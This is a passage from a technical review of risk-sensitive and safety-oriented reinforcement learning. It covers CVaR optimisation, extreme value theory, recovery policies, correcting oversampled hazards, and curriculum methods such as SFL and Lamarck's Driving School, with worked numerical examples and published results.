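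In a version of the Guarded Maze, the learned weight was high only near the start, where the safe and risky routes separate. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, training with the ordinary CVaR gradient left the robot near its starting point, while the mixture policy learned to move away from a region with unpredictable rewards. For the maze, however, the researchers supplied the best risk-neutral policy. In harder tasks, starting with a pre-trained risk-neutral network often gave worse results than training it alongside the rest of the mixture. The method also helps little if caution requires different behaviour almost everywhere.

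**Return capping**, Mead and colleagues' method, follows from a definition of CVaR that includes an adjustable threshold. If the threshold is fixed at its best value q, maximising CVaR is the same as maximising the average of min(R, q), where R is a trajectory's return. Every trajectory contributes to this average, but returns above q are counted as q.

With the slow and fast policies and α = 5%, the correct cap is 8, the slow policy's return. The slow policy then averages 8, and the fast one averages 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−100) = 6.92. The successful trajectories are now informative because they score 108 points more than a crash.

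Luo and Delage explain how to divide the capped return among the steps of a trajectory, so that the agent gets feedback throughout instead of only at the end. After each step, the program caps the running total and gives the agent the change in the capped total as its reward. If the cap is 8 and the original rewards are 5, 5 and −4, the running totals are 5, 10 and 6. The capped totals are 5, 8 and 6, so the new rewards are 5, 3 and −2.

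The correct cap is hard to set because it is a quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. In the example, any cap above about 9.1 would favour the fast policy. A cap that is too low removes the incentive to improve on a mediocre result. At a cap of zero, staying parked would score as well as driving slowly.

**Quantile gradients**, Luo and Delage's own method, use the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. Unlike CVaR, a quantile can be optimised one step at a time, so training can use every step of every trajectory.

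The program trains a network to predict the quantiles of the return from each state. It gives each trajectory a random target level β between 0 and α, then adjusts it as rewards arrive. In the simplest version, an action gets a credit of β if the result reaches the predicted β-quantile and β − 1 if it falls short. At β = 5%, these credits are 0.05 and −0.95, which balance if the result falls short 5% of the time. An action whose results fall short less often becomes more probable, so the policy can learn from good outcomes as well as bad ones. The program adds this gradient to the ordinary CVaR gradient and can phase out the added gradient during training.

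Luo and Delage compared these methods over ten runs, with only 20 trajectories per update. In the maze, the ordinary CVaR gradient failed. Policies trained with return capping and with quantile gradients both reached the goal, but only those trained with quantile gradients settled on the safe route in every run. In a lunar lander task where landing on the right added a large random reward or penalty, only quantile gradients produced policies that landed on the left almost every time. In that task, the mixture policy was only slightly better than the ordinary CVaR gradient.

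These results are encouraging, but they come from the developers of quantile gradients, who ran return capping without the data reuse in Mead and colleagues' original version. Return capping's results may therefore differ from the published ones. Luo and Delage do not know whether their quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point.

The dangers in these tests were also not rare. The agent received a random reward every time it entered the risky part of the maze or landed on the right, so it could quickly learn to avoid those places. If the hazard appeared in only one visit in 10,000, most batches of 20 trajectories would contain no example of it for even an efficient method to learn from.

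### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use in finance and meteorology, estimates the probability of severe events from milder ones. In the method known as peaks over threshold, the analyst chooses a high loss u and studies how far the larger losses exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once u is high enough. If X is the loss, the probability that it exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u at all, is about

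(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly extreme losses become less likely. The probability falls exponentially when ξ is zero and more slowly when ξ is positive. If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite.

With s as the probability of exceeding u divided by α, the average loss in the worst fraction α is

u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

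Suppose that 500 of 10,000 trajectories lose more than 20 points and that the designer wants the average loss of the worst 0.1%. A direct estimate would use only ten trajectories, while fitting the distribution uses all 500. With σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2, the estimated loss is 107. It would be 69 if ξ were zero and 141 if ξ were 0.3, so a small error in the shape parameter ξ can change the estimate substantially.

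If the threshold is too low, the generalised Pareto distribution may not describe the losses above it well. Raising the threshold improves the approximation in theory but leaves fewer excesses from which to estimate σ and ξ.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds this distribution into a critic. Its method, EVAC, learns most of the return distribution in the usual way but replaces the worst 4% with a generalised Pareto tail, whose scale and shape depend on the state and action. The policy then learns to improve the CVaR of the combined distribution.

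In the tests, simulated robots risked a large penalty whenever they moved too fast or leaned too far, but the penalty occurred only 3–5% of the time. The table shows how often robots trained with this method and with three other distributional methods entered the risky range.

| Robot | Risky steps, EVAC | Risky steps, other methods | Return, EVAC | Best return, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
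| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 588 |

EVAC lost almost no return on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d its return was less than a third of the best competing method's. In two navigation tasks, it entered hazards less often than the other methods and had a slightly higher return.

NS and colleagues also argue that the fitted tail makes quantile estimates less noisy. Their comparison overstates the advantage because it assumes as many samples from the tail as from the whole distribution. With the threshold at 96%, their formulas give a 49-fold reduction in variance at the 98% quantile. But only 4% of the samples lie beyond the threshold, and accounting for this leaves only about a twofold reduction. EVAC also fits the tail to its critic's own predictions of extreme returns, so errors in those predictions can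 carry over into the fit.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) applies the method to financial hedging. An agent that has sold an option must pay the buyer if a stock ends above an agreed price. It trades the stock every day for 63 days to offset the possible payment. The stock starts at 100 and the agreed price is 140, so the agent usually owes nothing, but a rare jump in the stock's price can cause a large loss.

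An earlier version of the method recalculated the risk after changing each policy parameter separately, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin instead calculate the scale and shape from the mean and variance of the excesses, so standard software can compute the gradient for all parameters at once. The program chooses a threshold with statistical tests and uses an ordinary CVaR estimate if none passes.

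Two hedging policies were trained to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, one with extreme value theory and the other with the ordinary estimate. They performed almost identically on 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths. On 3,000 paths chosen from the 0.1% with the highest option payments, the policy trained with extreme value theory had an average hedging loss of 10.0 and a largest loss of 84, compared with 17.5 and 114 for the other. It kept its advantage on these paths when the number of training paths was reduced from 400,000 to 50,000.

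Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this result does not imply an equal reduction in risk under ordinary market conditions. In a separate comparison with four training runs each, the two methods reached about the same average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. Extreme value theory mainly made early training faster and more consistent.

The method can extrapolate only if severe losses follow the same pattern as milder ones. Near misses from following too closely may help predict how bad a rear-end collision could be, but they provide no information about a brake failure. If a sample from the fast policy contains no crashes, every return is 10 and there is no tail to fit. Statistical tests do not solve this problem, because a good fit to the observed losses does not rule out a different kind of disaster.

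### Handing control to a recovery policy

Designers can try to make failures less serious instead of predicting the worst outcomes more accurately. In *SafeExplorer*, a separate recovery policy takes control when the main policy gets into trouble. The main policy can then explore more freely because a mistake need not end in damage or a manual reset.

The recovery policy also needs experience of failure, which it got by training on randomised falls. This is easier than simulating every cause of a fall, since a robot lying on its side may need the same movements to get up whether it slipped or tripped. However, the policy might fail to get the robot up from the face-down positions that its training left out.

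When a failure is irreversible, such as a car collision, the recovery policy has to take over before it happens, whereas a robot that falls may be able to stand up afterward. Taking over beforehand requires predicting the danger in time. A predictor that learns from past failures has the same shortage of data as the policy. If the threshold for taking over is very cautious, the recovery policy will interrupt many harmless actions.

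Stachowicz and Levine's experiments show how hard it is to learn to predict failure from scratch. They tested a safety critic, which estimates the probability of failure and rejects actions that seem too risky. On flat ground, it reduced rollovers only from 287 to 245. On a simulated running robot, it reduced failures from 152 to 63, but the robot's speed fell from 7.67 to 5.12. They note that the original safety-critic method first learned from unsafe experience in a separate setting, which wasn't available here.

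If the main policy is not penalized when another controller takes over to rescue it, it may learn to rely on rescues and behave more dangerously. Training therefore has to count a rescue as at least a partial failure, even when no damage occurs.

### When caution prevents learning

An agent that avoids uncertain actions may never find out which of them are safe. Suppose a familiar route always returns 8, while two critics predict returns of 12 and 6 for a new one. The average prediction is 9, so an agent that maximises expected return would try the new route. At α = 5%, the CVaR of the pooled predictions is 6, so a cautious agent that maximises CVaR would stay on the familiar route. If the new route actually returns 12, the cautious agent gets 4 points less than it could on every trip and never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

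In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Dann and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent can learn a cautious policy faster if it explores optimistically. For actions the agent has rarely tried, their method moves some of the predicted probability from the worst returns to the best. The agent then chooses the action with the highest CVaR under this adjusted prediction. The adjustment shrinks as the agent gains experience with an action, so its choices increasingly depend on the real risk. In their simulated tests, the agent learned cautious policies substantially faster than with other exploration methods.

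This optimistic approach is the reverse of RACER's, which steers the agent away from actions it has little data on. Optimism makes sense when mistakes during training do little harm, as in a simulator, because only the finished policy has to be safe. In the real world, optimism would lead the agent to try the actions whose worst outcomes it knows least about.

As a compromise, RACER starts the car at speeds where a crash is unlikely to do much damage, then gradually raises the speed limit. This works because slow driving provides some information about fast driving. It would not help with a danger that appears suddenly at high speed and gives no warning at lower speeds.

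## What does training on danger cost, and when does it mislead?

Training on dangerous situations can lower a policy's expected return in three ways. A cautious objective gives up some average return to improve the worst outcomes. A sampler that overrepresents danger, if left uncorrected, can make the policy more cautious than its designer intended. Episodes used for dangerous situations also leave fewer for ordinary ones. Each problem has a different remedy, so the designer needs to know which one lowered the average return before trying to fix it.

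### The price of a cautious objective

A policy that maximises CVaR can at best match the expected return of one that maximises expected return, and any shortfall depends on the risk level α.

In the running example, the fast policy returns 10 in 99% of trajectories and −100 in the 1% that crash, while the slow policy always returns 8. For any α of at least 1%, the fast policy's CVaR is 10 − 1.1/α, which is above 8 when α exceeds 55%. Lowering α from 100% to 60% therefore doesn't change which policy is chosen. Below 55%, the slow policy has the higher CVaR, and choosing it lowers the average return from 8.9 to 8.

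With only two policies, the best choice switches abruptly from one to the other as the risk level changes, but a real driver can pick a speed in between. Suppose a speed setting x between 0 and 1 gives a crash probability of 0.01 · x², with a return of 8 + 2x without a crash and −100 with one. The table shows the setting that maximises CVaR at each risk level.

| Risk level α | Best setting x | Crash probability | Expected return |
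|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 1 in 120 | 8.91 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 1 in 480 | 8.69 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 1 in 2,900 | 8.33 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 in 47,000 | 8.09 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 in 1.2 million | 8.02 |

The first steps towards caution sacrifice much less expected return per crash prevented than later ones. Lowering α from 100% to 50% reduces expected return, which already includes the −100 penalty for crashing, by about 37 points for each crash prevented. Lowering α from 5% to 1% reduces it by about 3,500 points per crash prevented. Whether these reductions are worthwhile depends on how much worse a crash is than its −100 penalty reflects.

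For a given α, a policy is on the mean–CVaR frontier if no other policy beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The frontier runs from the policy with the best mean to the policy with the best CVaR. Luo and colleagues note that CVaR becomes the ordinary mean as α approaches 100%, so the two ends meet. As α falls, the best-CVaR end moves towards lower average returns.

Trained policies often fall short of the best achievable trade-off between average return and risk, so it is hard to tell from experiments how much average return caution sacrifices. In the Guarded Maze, the policy trained with the standard CVaR gradient did worse than CeSoR's on both mean return and CVaR, so most of its lost return came from failed training rather than caution. By contrast, Paul and colleagues' ALOQ had fewer disasters and a better average than its rivals, which was possible only because the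 rivals had not found the policy with the best average.

### Caution that nobody asked for

If more than about 1.8% of the fast policy's episodes end in a crash, its average return falls below the slow policy's. The true crash rate is 1%, so a sampler that doubles the frequency of crashes, without correcting for it, is enough to make training select the slow policy. That policy earns 0.9 points less per trip at the true crash rate, and the designer never chose a cautious objective.

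*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of self-driving cars on icy roads. Ice is rare and hard to see in advance. A sampler that often makes the road icy gives the car useful practice, but the car may learn to drive slowly in fair weather, as if ice were common.

They also work out when this happens. Let θ be a condition such as ice and τ everything the agent has observed so far. The value of a policy π from that point is

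Σ P(θ|τ) · V(π|τ, θ), with P(θ|τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ|θ),

where the sum runs over the possible conditions. The sampler changes only P(θ), the frequency of each condition. If the observations leave just one possible condition, its probability is 1 whatever its frequency was, and oversampling does no harm. If several conditions remain possible, the sampler changes how likely each one appears to be.

Suppose ice covers the road on 1% of trips. The fast policy crashes only on ice, and driving fast on ice always ends in a crash. A warning light comes on in 90% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones. A sampler then makes half of all training trips icy.

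| Warning light | Chance of ice, natural frequency | Chance of ice in training |
|---|---|---|
| On | 8.3% | 90% |
| Off | 0.1% | 10% |

Driving slowly is better whenever the chance of ice is above 1.8%. At the natural frequency, the car should slow down only when the light is on, which gives an average return of 9.67. At the training frequency, the chance of ice is above 1.8% even with the light off, so the car learns to drive slowly on every trip and gets a return of 8. With a perfect light, the chance of ice would be 100% or 0% at either frequency, and the car would learn the right behaviour from both.

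Importance weights correct the problem but can be very noisy. The simplest alternative is to draw hidden conditions only at their natural frequency, but then the car hardly ever practises on ice. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps the dangerous training conditions and corrects what the agent learns from each step:

1. The sampler picks a condition, such as ice, and the agent drives in it.
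2. At each step, the program calculates how likely each condition is from the agent's observations and the natural frequencies.
3. It draws a possible current state from those probabilities and simulates the agent's action there.
4. The policy learns from the resulting reward and next state.

With the warning light off, the program would put ice under the car in only about 0.1% of these simulated steps, however icy the training roads were. Once the car is skidding, its observations reveal the ice, so the policy still gets plenty of practice at recovering. Jiang and colleagues proved that a policy optimal under this training objective is also optimal for the natural distribution in every situation that training covers. They report that SAMPLR learned robust policies in two test domains where the uncorrected method failed. SAMPLR requires knowing the natural frequencies and having a simulator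 that can jump to any chosen state.

### When the agent can see the danger coming

The same example suggests when a cautious objective reduces average return only slightly. The table compares the best average return with the average return of the policy that maximises CVaR at α = 5%.

| Warning light | Best average return | Average return of the CVaR policy | Cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.90 | 8.00 | 0.90 |
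| Right 90% of the time | 9.67 | 8.00 | 1.67 |
| Always right | 9.98 | 9.98 | 0 |

With a perfect warning light, the car slows down only on ice, and the same policy has the best mean and the best CVaR. Without a light, the car has to be careful on every trip. Caution lowers the mean return more with an imperfect light than with no light. The imperfect light raises the return of a policy that maximizes the mean, but ice without a warning still occurs in one trip in 1,000, which is often enough to keep the CVaR policy slow.

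This reasoning rests on an invented example, and the published averages allow only a rough check of it. In Greenberg and colleagues' server task, where the danger is visible in the queue of waiting requests, CeSoR's average cost was only 7% above the ordinary policy gradient's.

CeSoR still kept a fifth server running in quiet hours, probably because a new server takes two minutes to start and the agent sees a peak too late to have one ready. The task's settings imply that four servers would fall about 180 requests behind in the first two minutes of a peak, compared with about 60 for five.

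The guard in the maze is invisible, so a cautious agent must take the longer route every time. CeSoR's average return there was still only 2 points lower, because the detour is short. The amount of return lost to caution therefore also depends on how good the safe alternative is.

Some benchmarks are designed so that avoiding risk barely lowers expected return. In Luo and colleagues' lunar lander task, landing on the right adds a random reward that averages zero. An agent that always lands on the left avoids this risk without lowering its expected return, provided the left is as easy to reach. Their mixture policy ended with a return comparable to that of the risk-neutral method, as expected in such a task. A benchmark like this can show whether a method learns to avoid risk, but not how much return it would lose by doing so in other tasks.

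RoML's results fit the idea less well. Its agents can infer from experience which task they face, so oversampling the hard tasks should do little harm to the average return. But RoML raised the average return in only five of 18 comparisons. The agents may have taken too long to identify the task or had too little practice on the easier tasks.

### Practice taken from ordinary situations

If half of a 400-episode batch contains a rare hazard, about 200 episodes remain for everything else. Estimates of how to handle ordinary situations then have a typical error about 1.4 times as large as they would with all 400, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. Koprulu and colleagues suspected this effect when their method did worse in the easiest contexts. RePULSe's search halved the number of policy updates it could make.

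Training on dangerous situations can also improve performance in ordinary ones. A car that learns to brake smoothly for an erratic driver will probably brake better for a calm one. Ordinary performance drops most when the two kinds of situation require different skills and the network is small.

Longer training should reduce this loss, but it won't change an objective that favors caution or remove the bias of an uncorrected sampler. Designers could therefore separate the sources of loss with two extra runs, one much longer and one with exact importance weights. If the average return is still low in both, the likely causes are the objective or training that is stuck.

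### Is risk a good guide to what is worth practising?

When episodes are limited, the most dangerous situations are not always the best ones to practise. Some crashes are unavoidable, and in Chen and Xie's two-stage example, the stage with the most losses was the wrong one to work on.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) choose tasks that the agent sometimes solves. They score each task by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and provides a good example to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement.

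*Actor-Curator* (2026) makes a similar case for language models that get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Some common training methods rescale each reward using the average and spread of rewards across a group of attempts. The paper shows that the rescaled reward then has an average size of 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This size indicates roughly how much a problem changes the policy.

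| Success rate p | Failure rate | p(1 − p) | 2√(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.20 |

A sampler that chose tasks by failure rate would pick the one in the first row, even though the middle task's learnability is 25 times that of either of the others.

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), periodically runs the current policy on random levels and keeps those with the highest scores. By default, it tries 5,000 levels and keeps 1,000 after every 50 rounds of training. Half of the training levels come from this set and half are random.

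In one test, a simulated robot had to find its way past obstacles using laser range readings. All methods had similar average success rates over random solvable levels, but SFL did better on the levels where each policy was weakest. SFL's extra trial runs take computing time, so it made fewer policy updates to keep its total no higher than a leading rival's.

A comparison method that scored levels by failure rate alone did about as well as SFL when the researchers removed unsolvable levels beforehand, but poorly when they left them in. Failure rate can therefore be a good guide if someone can filter out the impossible cases, which is often hard outside a maze.

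However, learnability is poorly suited to rare disasters because it ignores how bad a failure is. A task with a 1% chance of a fatal crash scores far below one where the agent scrapes the kerb half the time. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that when outcomes are not simply success or failure, the variance of the return could replace p(1 − p), which would take severity into account. If a crash loses 1,000 points and a scrape loses 1, the variances are 9,900 and 0.25, so the task with the crash risk ranks first.

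Luck can also keep a task's score high when the agent has nothing left to learn. If a guard randomly blocks the only route in half of all episodes, p stays at 0.5, which gives the highest possible score. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit SFL to tasks with deterministic rules and two possible outcomes.

The score also depends on only a few trial runs. *Frontier Learning* (2026), another method for language models, gives a problem a score of zero if the model solves it in none or all of its attempts. With eight attempts, a problem that the model gets wrong 1% of the time would look fully mastered 92% of the time. This matters little for mathematics exercises, but in safety training it would hide the rare failures that designers are looking for. The method does periodically return to old groups of problems, which gives it more chances to detect such failures.

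### Letting training distributions compete

In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare whole training distributions by how well a driver performs after training on them, which avoids choosing a score for individual situations.

Each candidate distribution specifies features such as traffic density, speeds, gaps between vehicles and road layout. In each of 12 generations, ten drivers each train on a different candidate for 25,000 steps. The program then tests the drivers, keeps the best candidates and creates new ones by copying, combining and altering their settings. Each new candidate also inherits a trained driver, so skills build up over the generations.

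The full search takes 3 million training steps. To make the result reusable, Ye and colleagues averaged the best distributions into a fixed sequence of six stages, the Lamarckian Training Strategy (LTS), which takes 300,000 steps. Fast, dense traffic comes in the third stage, and the last two stages have slow or smooth traffic with large gaps, so the sequence does not become steadily more dangerous.

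The drivers in the table were tested in the MetaDrive simulator on 100 recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset and 83 from nuScenes. "Replay" trains on recorded traffic, "curriculum" goes from easy to hard, and CAT generates likely collisions. Each row is an average over five runs except the last, which is one driver from a single search.

| Training strategy | Overall score | Success, Waymo | Collisions, Waymo | Success, nuScenes | Collisions, nuScenes |
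|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 78.6 | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Curriculum | 79.8 | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% |
| CAT | 80.1 | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| LTS | 82.7 | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% |
| Best driver from the full search | 84.0 | 82.0% | 16.0% | 78.3% | 13.3% |

Ye and colleagues report that, compared with replay, the full search reduced performance loss (100 minus the overall score) by 25.07% and LTS reduced it by 19.13%. Compared with CAT, the risk-based method, LTS reduced the loss by only about 13%. LTS also had slightly more collisions than CAT on nuScenes, although the difference is well within the variation between runs.

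The best driver's lead over LTS comes entirely from nuScenes, where it completed about eight more scenes. One search and 83 scenes are weak evidence for that lead. The search also used separate nuScenes scenes to choose among distributions, which gave both the best driver and LTS an indirect advantage over methods that never used that dataset. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the nuScenes results are therefore not a test on an entirely new kind of data. They add that their results depend on the scenario generator and the evaluation, and that they have not yet tried other simulators and learning algorithms.

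CAT scored only 1.5 points above replay, which is within the variation between runs, so likely collisions were not an especially good guide to overall performance in this study, though they may still be a good guide to safety. The overall score penalises a collision only about 1.4 times as heavily as failing to finish, and it cannot detect dangers that occur once in a million trips. A search for the highest average score would discard a distribution that prevented such accidents if it also made the driver a little slower to finish. To use this approach for rare dangers, a designer would have to include their harm in the score and measure them with a separate sampler.

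### Hazards the sampler cannot produce

All these methods can choose only among situations that the simulator can create, and importance weights cannot make up for the ones it leaves out. Jiang and colleagues' analysis assumes that training includes every condition that occurs naturally, and they point out that the policy may do badly in any that are missing.

Some gaps come from the form of the sampler. In the server task, for example, no setting could produce exactly one peak in more than about 37% of episodes. A more flexible sampler can fix this.

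Other gaps come from the simulator itself. If its designer never included pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, no setting will produce them. Drawing extra episodes at natural frequencies doesn't help either, because those episodes come from the same simulator. The missing hazard has to come from an outside source, such as accident reports or recordings of real traffic.

Training heavily on some hazards could make a policy worse at handling a hazard the training omits. Suppose a generator often makes the car ahead brake suddenly but never puts a cyclist in the next lane. The policy may learn that swerving always works, and swerve more readily than a policy with less training on danger. The published comparisons do not measure this effect, so how often it occurs is unknown.

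### Testing on the training generator

A test that uses the training generator provides no evidence about situations the generator cannot produce. Rutherford and colleagues drew their main test levels from the generator that every method had trained on. This is a fair way to compare samplers, but it has that limitation, so their separate test on hand-designed levels is a useful addition.

To measure performance on the worst levels, they ran each policy ten times on each of 10,000 levels, picked the levels with the lowest success rates and then ran the policy on those again. The second set of runs matters because some levels look hard by chance. If a policy succeeded 90% of the time on every level, the worst 1% of levels would show a success rate of about 58% in the first set of runs and about 90% in the second.

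Ye and colleagues tested their drivers on unaltered recorded scenes, which give better evidence of performance in ordinary traffic than scenes altered by a generator. But they used only 183 scenes, which contain few rare dangers. Even if a driver had passed all of them, its failure rate in similar scenes could still have been as high as about 1.6%, at 95% confidence.
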